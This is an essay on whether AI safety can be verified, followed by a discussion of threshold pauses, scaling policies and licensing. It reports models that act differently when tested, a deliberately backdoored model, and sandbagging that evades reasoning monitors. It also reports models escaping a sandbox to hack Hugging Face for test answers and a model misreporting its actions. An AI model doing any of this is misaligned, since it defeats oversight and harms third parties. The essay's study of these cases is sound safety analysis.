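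In February 2026, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes what seems to be the same case, in which the evaluator found that the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra in six environments and found a low rate of misbehaviour, but concluded that this was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. It had only three days for the tests, and Astra wrote that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. The rate for GPT-5.5 at the second-highest setting was 27.7%.

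OpenAI has tried to get around the problem by making its tests more realistic. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to AI agents, removed the last step of each conversation, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new one in a simulated workspace. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, which a reasonable user would strongly object to, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Astra showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these runs, far less often than in Apollo's tests but more often than Sol's 2.8%. When OpenAI left out every case in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

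This is the best evidence that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, but it compares the two models on ordinary office work, and OpenAI treats it as a signal about risk inside the company rather than a direct measure of safety elsewhere. Neither model produced a case in the monitor's most severe category, misbehaviour as part of a broader plan. By the formula above, that rules out only rates higher than about one in 18,000.

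### Why passing cannot identify a good system

Evaluation awareness also undermines behavioural testing in a more basic way, as Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves. He treats alignment as a hidden property of a system, which he writes as θ. An evaluation E produces some set of data D, and each possible θ gives each possible set of data a probability, P_θ(D). Passing the evaluation identifies θ only if no other hidden property θ′ would give exactly the same probabilities. Two systems are indistinguishable under E if

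P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every D that E can produce

Now suppose a system receives a signal that correlates, even imperfectly, with being tested, such as an unusually tidy prompt. A system with bad aims could follow the rules when the signal is present and pursue those aims otherwise. Its results under E could exactly match those of a well-aligned system, and no analysis of the results could tell the two apart, even after more tests of the same sort.

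Santos-Grueiro also trained a version of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, that complied perfectly when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and behaved differently when the prompt conveyed the same thing only implicitly. He built this behaviour in deliberately, so the example shows that such systems can exist, but not how often ordinary training produces them. The theorem requires a system flexible enough to switch between two ways of behaving, and a signal that triggers the switch. The argument would not apply if testers could make a test indistinguishable from real use.

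Nor does the theorem make tests useless, as Santos-Grueiro himself stresses. How much a pass should change someone's mind depends on how likely a badly aligned model would be to pass. Bayes' rule gives the answer most simply in odds:

odds of bad aims after a pass = odds before × P(pass | bad aims) / P(pass | good aims)

Suppose an observer starts with a 20% suspicion that a model hides bad aims, which is odds of 1 to 4. A model with good aims passes a safety test 95% of the time and otherwise fails by accident. If a model with bad aims recognises every test and always passes, a pass multiplies the odds by 1/0.95, and the probability of bad aims rises from 20% to about 21%. It rises because only models with good aims ever fail, so a pass is slight evidence of bad aims. If a model with bad aims passes only 60% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.95 and the probability falls to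 about 14%, which few people would accept if much were at stake.

A failed test is more informative than a passed one. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and that unsafe models fail a test 40% of the time and safe ones 5%. A failure raises that chance to 67%, while a pass lowers it only to 14%. Test results are therefore much better evidence of danger than of safety, even when no model is deceiving its testers.

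How much a passed test shows depends on whether a bad model's true pass rate is closer to 60% or to 100%, and rising evaluation awareness pushes it towards 100%. In July 2026, Apollo reported that companies' reinforcement learning, the stage in which they reward models for good answers, makes models more inclined to seek reward. In a test, that means doing whatever the model believes the grader wants. A drop in visible misbehaviour could therefore come from better aims or from a better guess about what the grader wants. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* argues on these grounds that some of the behaviour OpenAI's report presents as better alignment may be a warning sign.

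### Reading a model's reasoning

If behaviour alone cannot show whether a system is safe, testers need some way to examine what produces that behaviour. Today's leading models offer a partial way, because they work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers can have another AI system read this text, called a chain of thought, and flag signs of bad intent. A model's monitorability is how well this method works on it.

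OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra writes less, and its reasoning more often omits the evidence a monitor would need. It also has much more control over its written reasoning. In comparisons of reasoning of similar length, Astra followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. The AI Security Institute found that Astra, without writing any reasoning, could solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, though it cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

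In one experiment, OpenAI instructed two models, Sol and Astra, to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge without being caught. A monitor that read only the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's underperformance but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to hide its ability this way. A developer who cannot detect deliberate underperformance cannot fully trust a low score on a capability evaluation.

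Most of these results show what Astra can do when told to, but Astra also became harder to monitor without being told to. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target. When the company also mentioned that a monitor was reading Astra's reasoning, without asking it to hide anything, Astra wrote less and the monitor caught substantially fewer of the successful attacks. But a monitor that could see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning caught every successful attack, and OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. Still, monitorability is declining, and OpenAI writes that if later models show similar declines, it would probably soon have much less confidence in its current monitoring.

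### Reading the parameters

A model's written reasoning may be incomplete or misleading, but its parameters determine everything it does. Amodei therefore puts much of his hope in interpretability. He accepts that because AI systems are opaque, developers "can't fully set the limits on their behavior". He argues that if people could look inside a model, they might find and block every way of tricking it into giving dangerous answers, instead of discovering each one by trial and error. In principle, interpretability could also avoid the limits set by Santos-Grueiro's theorem, which covers only tests of behaviour. A system that behaves well because of good aims should differ internally from one that behaves well because it has noticed the test.

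Neel Nanda, whose warning of June 2024 MIRI quotes, leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, reports that Nanda now considers his most ambitious vision for the field "probably dead", because he sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. Nanda (2025) explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team has therefore given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now works on narrower tools that it can check against today's models.

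Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), finds current interpretability methods "very far" from providing the confidence needed to support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. An older hope was to understand a network well enough to justify claiming that it would remain safe in situations unlike its training. The plan calls this extremely ambitious and probably out of reach of current techniques. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review, reports progress: researchers can pick out meaningful features inside networks, trace the parts that perform a task, and intervene to change behaviour. But it also notes that the field has largely left untested its assumption that such understanding makes systems safer, and that researchers score their methods in incompatible ways.

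Interpretability has had some success against evaluation awareness. Li and colleagues describe several earlier studies in which researchers found a model's internal signal for being in a test, weakened it, and saw the model's safety-relevant behaviour change. Testers can use this to study how a model behaves when it is less convinced that it is being tested. The technique requires access to the model's internals and works only as well as testers understand the signal. It improves a test considerably, but passing the test still wouldn't prove that the model is safe.

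### What tests can still support

Tests that show inability can be strong evidence, especially for weaker models. A model that can't carry out a simple plan won't carry out a secret one, whatever its aims, so testers don't need to know what those aims are. In August 2024, Apollo found that GPT-4o reasoned well about other people's beliefs in question-and-answer tests but could do little with this ability as an agent. Apollo judged the model unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. Testers may always miss some ability, as the GPT-4 Turbo example shows, but if a model falls far enough short of what such scheming requires, they can miss a good deal and still be right.

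Barnett and Thiergart would call even this a lower bound, which seems too strict for models that are obviously weak. Their concern has more force for the models of 2026. As late as December 2025, Apollo wrote that GPT-5.2 was unlikely to be capable of causing a catastrophe through scheming. It then found that GPT-5.3-Codex scored almost perfectly on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research, and better than the human comparison group. In its later 2026 summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo instead reported no evidence of substantially more risk than in earlier models. OpenAI still argues in some areas that its models lack dangerous capabilities. For example, it judges that Astra has not reached its "High" threshold for AI systems that improve themselves. It can no longer make this argument about hacking, where Astra has reached the highest level on the company's scale.

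Once a model is capable enough, the case for its safety has to rest on its aims, or on safeguards that would hold even if its aims were bad. Researchers can combine several imperfect methods to make that case. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda expects that current research, in interpretability or anything else, will not produce a highly reliable way of checking a superintelligent system. He still wants a portfolio of methods that includes decoys, tests that try to trick the model, monitoring and interpretability. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that if people "get the early stages right", they could be fairly confident that a system is not sabotaging them.

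The Bayes example shows why a portfolio of weak tests could work. If a bad model passes any one test 60% of the time, and ten tests are independent, the chance that a model has bad aims falls from 20% to about 0.25% after it passes all ten.

This result depends mostly on the tests being independent, though. Suppose the observer splits the 20% suspicion in half. There is a 10% chance that the model has bad aims and recognises and passes every test, and a 10% chance that it has bad aims and passes each test 60% of the time. Ten passes almost rule out the second kind of bad model, but the chance of bad aims is still about 17%, almost entirely from the first kind. Ten more tests would not help. Pessimists therefore worry more about an ability such as evaluation awareness, which could defeat many methods at once, than about the weakness of any one method. This is why a portfolio should include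 methods that fail for different reasons. For example, monitoring a model's actions does not depend on the model's honesty in its written reasoning.

People who oppose a halt also point out that nobody certifies any technology with certainty. Passengers board aeroplanes that could crash, and patients take medicines whose rarest side effects no trial was large enough to detect. Regulators would have to ground every aircraft if they required proof of safety. This objection is fair against anyone who demands certainty, but the pessimists' case needs only a much lower standard. In aviation, engineers usually aim for any given type of catastrophic failure to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers don't fly the billions of hours needed to check this. They calculate the rate from what they know about the parts and how they fit together, and nobody has that knowledge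 about a neural network. A neural network might also behave differently when it is being tested, which an aeroplane doesn't do.

Engineers acquired much of this knowledge about aviation from accidents. Zack Korman hopes people will learn from AI failures in the same way, but they can do so only if they can recover from those failures. A fairly weak test may be good enough for a system whose worst failure is a crash, but it leaves far too much risk if the worst failure is permanent, even when both sides agree on every number.

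### Impossible now and impossible in principle

Claims that nobody can verify a system's safety vary widely in strength. Barnett and Thiergart restrict theirs to the "current paradigm" of judging AI systems by their observed behaviour. Within it, they argue, more thorough testing cannot remove the limits on verifying safety. Santos-Grueiro proves his result, but only for behavioural tests of systems that can detect signs that they are being tested. He writes that verification would need information from beyond a system's inputs and outputs, but his proof does not show that this information is unobtainable.

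Westover (2026) goes a little further in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, an essay for the AI Futures Project. He argues that nobody yet has a convincing way, "even in theory", to show that a model powerful enough to do serious harm is safe. He does not seem to think the task hopeless, since he also wants researchers to develop a science of risk assessment. He wants governments to restrict AI research immediately and to seek an international ban that would last until that science exists.

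There is fairly good evidence that no current test can show an opaque system is safe. Testers can't rule out hidden abilities in the strongest models, models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide, and interpretability researchers don't claim to be able to read a system's aims. None of this shows that verification is impossible in principle. MIRI's own policy assumes it is possible, since the halt would lift once there were good grounds for thinking superhuman systems can be safe. Anyone who believed nobody could ever have such grounds would have to ask for a permanent ban.

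The distinction also affects how laboratories should use the time they have. If the obstacle is opacity, further work on behavioural tests will eventually reach the limit set by Santos-Grueiro's theorem, and researchers should put more effort into interpretability or into building systems that people can understand from the start. Nanda's remarks suggest that current interpretability methods will not be enough by themselves. OpenAI hopes to restore some of the monitorability it has lost, and is looking into methods that read a model's internal signals instead of its written reasoning. It has also promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", which the system card does not specify, unless it finds new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations.

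## Pauses triggered by capability thresholds

Under a threshold pause, developers may continue until an evaluation provides a warning that a model has become dangerous. This is a more modest use of evaluations than certifying that a system is safe. How much protection it gives depends on how early the warning comes and how developers respond.

### From a named danger to a stop

A developer first names a capability that would make a catastrophe much more likely. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, covers AI systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons. The developer tests its models for the capability as they grow stronger and decides which safeguards a model with it would need. For this threshold, Anthropic uses classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations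 and block dangerous content. It also controls which users may bypass them, pays outsiders to find ways around its defences, and guards the model's parameters against theft. If a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready, the developer pauses until they are.

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and Anthropic promised to pause training or delay deployment whenever its models became too capable for the safeguards in place. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them when it knew more. It activated the level 3 safeguards in May 2025.

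OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a revised version with two thresholds in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human help.

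Under its own framework, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches the High capability threshold. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also have them during development, whether or not it plans a release. This second requirement doesn't apply to High models, so OpenAI can keep training and testing them while it works on the safeguards.

### The case for waiting until danger shows

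Although Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop this kind of policy in 2023, he put the chance of ending up in a world run by misaligned AI at somewhere between 10% and 90% if developers built advanced systems soon and without changing course. (He is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.) If everyone shared his views, he wrote, governments would enforce a worldwide pause on raising general AI capability, building more of the hardware for large training runs, and improving the relevant algorithms. This pause, which is very close to what MIRI wants, would lift only when people could go further with negligible risk of catastrophe, which might take decades.

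Karnofsky promoted threshold pauses because most people did not share his views. Some thought the risks were far-fetched. Others expected researchers to deal with them in time, or cared more about keeping the United States ahead of other countries. He thought all of them could accept that a company should stop if its model turned out to be dangerous and it had no adequate protection. Once people agreed that some conditions would justify a pause, they could argue about tightening those conditions.

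He also worried that a campaign for an immediate pause might produce a ban on large training runs in a few countries, while researchers elsewhere kept improving chips and algorithms. Progress could be extremely fast when the ban ended, and the public might conclude that the campaigners had raised a false alarm.

An anonymous researcher, apparently at a large AI company, argued in the 2023 debate that a threshold pause would be better than an immediate temporary pause, even if campaigners could get either. A threshold pause would give safety researchers more powerful models to study, and it would probably last longer because the evidence of danger would be clearer when it began. Companies would also find it easier to accept, since they would not have to give up anything they were already doing. The researcher thought a permanent worldwide ban, combined with one closely monitored government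 project, might be the best outcome, but did not consider it realistic.

In the simple model of delay and risk used earlier, the value of a threshold pause depends heavily on whether its trigger fires in time. Suppose an immediate pause would last two years, a threshold pause would last ten, and alignment research is making good progress (τ = 5). Two years of research would remove about 33% of the risk and ten years about 86%. The threshold pause is then the better choice if its trigger has more than a 38% chance of firing before someone builds a fatal model. If both pauses would last equally long, the threshold pause does worse on this measure because it might never start. It could still be the better choice if research went much faster with stronger models to study.

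### Warnings that come too late

The opponents mainly worry that the trigger will fire too late or not at all, because tests can miss what a model can do. Supporters reply that developers can set the threshold well below the point of real danger and keep testing. For instance, the anonymous researcher suggested stopping any AI agent that completed ten or more of the tasks METR had designed to detect the ability to survive and spread without human help.

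Anthropic's first policy set this margin at a sixfold increase in effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A model that passed the tests was supposed to be at least that far from the threshold. Anthropic would test again after every fourfold increase, so the next model tested would still need at least 1.5 times as much effective compute to reach the threshold.

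How much time this gives depends on the pace of progress. In its current policy, Anthropic illustrates a different point by imagining effective compute growing ninefold a year, threefold from more computing power and threefold from better algorithms. At that rate, a sixfold margin would last about ten months. At double speed, which in Anthropic's terms means 81-fold growth in a year, it would last about five.

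In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. It dropped that number in October 2024 and instead required itself to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. This put the burden of proof on the developer, where pessimists think it belongs.

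By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study is finished, more powerful models are available.

When unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold, Anthropic has applied the safeguards anyway, as it did with level 3. This is a good way to handle a trigger that might come too late, if the safeguards exist and the company can afford them. Being cautious means giving up much more at a threshold where the only known safeguard is to stop.

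### Better methods on an old model

A model can also become more dangerous after its developer has stopped scaling, as GPT-4 Turbo did when researchers gave it better supporting software. Karnofsky was particularly worried about theft, because whoever stole a model could keep improving it. Developers can also train a new model with the same computing power and a better algorithm. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustration, this alone would use up a sixfold margin in about twenty months.

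Supporters of threshold pauses reply that a halt has the same weakness. They are right about a halt that only caps the size of training runs, which is why Yudkowsky wanted the cap to fall as methods improved. Governments could also ban research into better methods, but they could do that after a model crossed a threshold as well as today. The problem is worse for a company that pauses alone, because it cannot control research elsewhere, and its paused model may become easy for others to surpass. So the objection applies mostly to voluntary pauses, and much less to a threshold pause that governments enforce worldwide.

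### Companies as their own judges

At present, companies write the thresholds and decide whether their own models have crossed them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If they justify going ahead largely by the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides.

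*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) argues that OpenAI could follow its framework without taking any particular safety measure. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds the new structure more sensible than the old one but concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI does not state how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

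Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, has said he felt enormous pressure to find that its models lacked the abilities that would put them over the higher thresholds. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one, its policy would have required it to slow down or stop alone, which would have badly hurt the company. He does not think Anthropic actually made unreasonable judgements, but a company that is worse off for reporting danger has an incentive to understate it.

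Supporters saw the voluntary policies as a first draft that companies could test and lawmakers could then make binding, and never meant companies to be the final judges. This has partly happened. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, notes that such policies have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But these laws mostly require developers to publish and follow a plan for managing risk, and Karnofsky concedes that lawmakers have not come close to requiring companies to pause. Legislators could also give the decision to pause to an outside authority, which would make the threshold pause more like a licensing regime.

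### Thresholds that no known safeguard can meet

In 2023 some critics complained that Anthropic's level 3 requirements amounted to a checklist the company could complete whenever it chose to spend the money, so its promise to pause might cause a delay but not a long stop. Defenders replied that level 4 would be the real test.

At the higher capability levels, however, nobody knows how to put all the required safeguards in place. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cites, the security needed to stop the most capable states from stealing a model is "currently not possible". Alignment is even harder. Once AI systems can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Nobody can yet make that argument for an opaque and highly capable system. A company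 that took such a threshold seriously would have to stop when it reached it, and could not say when it would resume.

Supporters of threshold pauses can accept this. Until the threshold was reached, people would use weaker systems and researchers would learn from them, and then everyone would stop for a reason they could all see. A halt that starts today gives up those benefits to avoid relying on the trigger to work. But the argument for threshold pauses assumes that everyone stops, which a policy that binds only one company cannot bring about.

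In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching such capabilities within two years. He thought the only plausible ways to have the required protections by then were to pause, perhaps for years, or to put so much into security that the effect would be similar. He did not think Anthropic should do this while others went ahead.

### Anthropic withdraws its pledge

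On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a third version of its policy without the promise to pause. Karnofsky had led the rewriting. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that it had acted because of "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. In its own explanation, Anthropic added that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, and that its uncertainty about whether a model had crossed one made a weak case for asking the whole industry to act. It also did not expect to be able to meet the requirements at the higher levels without help from others.

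The old pledge was always conditional. Williams and Freund note that its first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many people still understood the pledge as binding, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the company broke its commitments.

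Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps its level 3 protections and publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. It still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk, and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. It says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but it makes no promise to delay in a close race with careless competitors, the situation that worries pessimists most.

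Anthropic also removed a threshold for automated AI research. Its old policy required the company to show how it had reduced the risk from misaligned models once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, its new policy kept only a higher threshold.

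Under the July 2026 wording, a model crosses the remaining threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend points to further acceleration. METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to comes close to meeting the first of these three conditions. Even if Anthropic agreed that it had crossed the threshold, it would have to stop only in the two situations described above.

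Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new policy, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They came to see it as better than the alternatives because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. Invoking the escape clause would have tempted the company to play down how much risk its own models added. They also thought that, by its own logic, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

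This is good evidence for MIRI's view that a company in a race will not keep a promise to stop alone when doing so would hurt it. It is weaker evidence against thresholds set by law, because Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing its pledge was that its competitors were not bound by it.

### OpenAI's allowance for careless rivals

OpenAI had already dealt with the same problem in April 2025 by writing an exception into its framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception at the time.

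These conditions make a sudden collapse less likely, but they tie OpenAI's standards to those of the least careful company at the frontier. If every developer adopted the same clause, each could lower its safeguards to slightly above those of the weakest. A worldwide rule, whether a threshold pause or a halt, would remove this excuse for lowering safeguards.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack of July 2026 exposed a different weakness. Hugging Face disclosed that AI systems had broken into its infrastructure and reached a limited set of data and several accounts. OpenAI acknowledged only days later that its models were responsible, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* from Profile.ru. OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model in an environment that was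 supposed to be cut off from the internet. Some of the tasks were deliberately unsolvable. The models found flaws in OpenAI's systems, used them to get online, and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers.

OpenAI had time to intervene before the agents breached Hugging Face. When it later replayed the incident, its new monitoring system raised the alarm more than 30 hours before the breach, Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports.

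The harm happened during the kind of test that is supposed to provide the warning. OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that stage only for models rated Critical. The company first said in August that it could not rule out this rating for a model, Astra, which had no part in the attack. OpenAI was still researching two of the dangers involved, AI systems acting autonomously for long periods and undermining safeguards, and had set no thresholds for them. A threshold pause could cover such cases if developers had to contain and monitor every frontier model before testing it. OpenAI has since moved in this direction and now monitors its strongest models during training and testing, which it estimates takes about 20% extra computing power.

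### Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the closest example so far of a threshold pause working as its designers intended. In August 2026, the company's preliminary tests could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and invited government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before its release.

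OpenAI also stopped deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of this type on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, said teams could not resume their work until it met the new standard, however long that took.

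The pause was real but short. OpenAI released Astra in September with a Critical rating for hacking, which the framework allows if the company's leaders judge that the safeguards are sufficient. Outside testers had some influence but could not veto the release, and Apollo had only three days with the model. OpenAI, which wanted to sell the model, decided when to end the pause.

OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that summer, as its models approached or crossed thresholds, many of which dated back to 2023. Anthropic had also rewritten its policy before reaching its higher thresholds. It had relaxed its promises, while OpenAI announced tougher safeguards, but either company can change its rules again.

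Another stop followed an accident on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. Nobody had to prove that a model had crossed a capability threshold, because the halt responded to behavior already observed. The company has also built a control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

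The strongest evidence that a company will give something up for safety is OpenAI's decision to shelve its next flagship model. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI writes that it holds back models "like GPT‑6.1 Astra" when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. It has introduced safety cases and asks for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and accepts that this slows its releases. No law required this, which counts against the view that commercial pressure always wins. But the decision covers one model at one company, and holding back a release does not protect anyone from what a model does before release. The escapes of July and September both began inside OpenAI, during testing and training.

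## Licences granted on proof of safety

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra only after training it. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user. Under a strict licensing regime, OpenAI would have had to persuade an outside authority that the model would be safe before starting to train it. The authority could have refused just because nobody knew how the model would turn out.

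Under a threshold pause, missing evidence does not stop a developer. When Anthropic's biology trial produced ambiguous results in early 2026, the company's policy left it to decide how cautious to be, whereas a licensing authority would have had reason to refuse permission.

Few actual proposals go that far. In 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations for federal testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Complying with the testing programme is a weaker requirement than proving that the model is safe.

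A draft bill that Anthropic pitched to members of Congress in October 2026 would instead put the burden of proof on the government. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. If nobody could tell how dangerous a model was, its developer could go ahead.

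The protection a licence offers also depends on which step requires it. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, warns that companies are so eager to launch that any check before release "could easily turn out to be rushed". She would rather have someone assess the most capable models inside each company every few months, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). A licence for releases alone would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which began while OpenAI was still testing its models. To cover such dangers, the authority would have to license training and internal use as well.

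### Three ways to argue that a model is safe

A developer would submit a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that this document has to show that a system is safe enough for a particular setting, and that such documents are already common in aviation and nuclear power. A model that is safe enough in a sealed laboratory might not be safe enough on the open internet. The authority would decide how much risk to accept as "safe enough".

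Developers can argue that a model is safe because it is unable to do serious harm. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that this was probably the cleanest argument for the models of the time. The argument stops working once a model is good enough at something dangerous. Anthropic added that it was not yet obvious how to rule out certain threats once AI systems had sophisticated strategic abilities.

They can also argue that isolation, monitoring and people who can shut the model down would contain it, even if it is capable of harm and inclined to cause it. Testers can check this by attacking the defences. OpenAI, for example, has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its research systems and reach the internet. But the defences must hold against a model's real abilities, including any that the testers have not found. OpenAI's defences failed in July, and the company now says that sandboxing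 alone should not be relied on to contain highly capable models.

The remaining argument is that people can trust the model because, although it could do harm, it has no aims that would lead it to. This is the hardest argument to support, because nobody can inspect a system's aims and a model may behave well only because it has detected a test. In practice, a developer would combine all three arguments, but as models became stronger, the developer would rely increasingly on trust, for which the evidence is weakest.

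Drug regulators have approved medicines before anyone fully understood how they worked, so opacity alone does not make licensing impossible. They could do this because companies had tested the medicines on people much like the eventual patients, a drug cannot recognise a trial and behave differently in it, and regulators can withdraw a drug that turns out to be harmful. Nuclear regulators cannot rely on trial and error for the worst accidents, but they can rely on well-understood physics. An authority that had to license a superintelligence could rely on neither trial and error nor a well-understood science.

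### A strict standard or a lower one

If the pessimists are right about opacity, no developer can supply strong evidence that a dangerous model is safe. A licensing authority that demanded such evidence would therefore be imposing a halt in effect. If it licensed such models anyway, it would be accepting weaker evidence than it should, and its licences would be falsely reassuring.

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling untrusted AI systems, considered what he called a high-assurance safety case for an AI system that can do the work of virtually any human expert. It would be a thorough, auditable argument that a company's total chance of causing an existential catastrophe is below about 0.25%. He chose that figure as roughly the level at which he would find it acceptable to proceed without further delay. Delay could also mean more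 deaths, since about 0.7% of the world's people die each year and advanced AI might save some of them. He was sympathetic to a higher limit, such as 1%.

Greenblatt thought that scheming would be especially hard to rule out. If every piece of evidence turned out well, he could imagine lowering his estimate of the chance that the system was scheming to about 3%, but he gave only about a 15% chance to the evidence being that favourable. To get from 3% to 0.25%, the developer would need further evidence. Its strength is measured by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the system is safe than if it is not. If p is the starting risk and q is the highest risk that the authority will accept, the ratio has to be at least

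[p / (1 − p)] ÷ [q / (1 − q)]

With p = 3% and q = 0.25%, the odds have to fall from 0.031 to 0.0025, a ratio of about 12. Greenblatt put it at 13. The calculation cautiously assumes that a scheming system would cause a catastrophe unless stopped. The table gives the ratio for other starting points and limits.

| Risk before the evidence | To reach 5% | To reach 1% | To reach 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
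| 20% | 5 | 25 | 100 |
| 10% | 2 | 11 | 44 |
| 3% | None needed | 3 | 12 |

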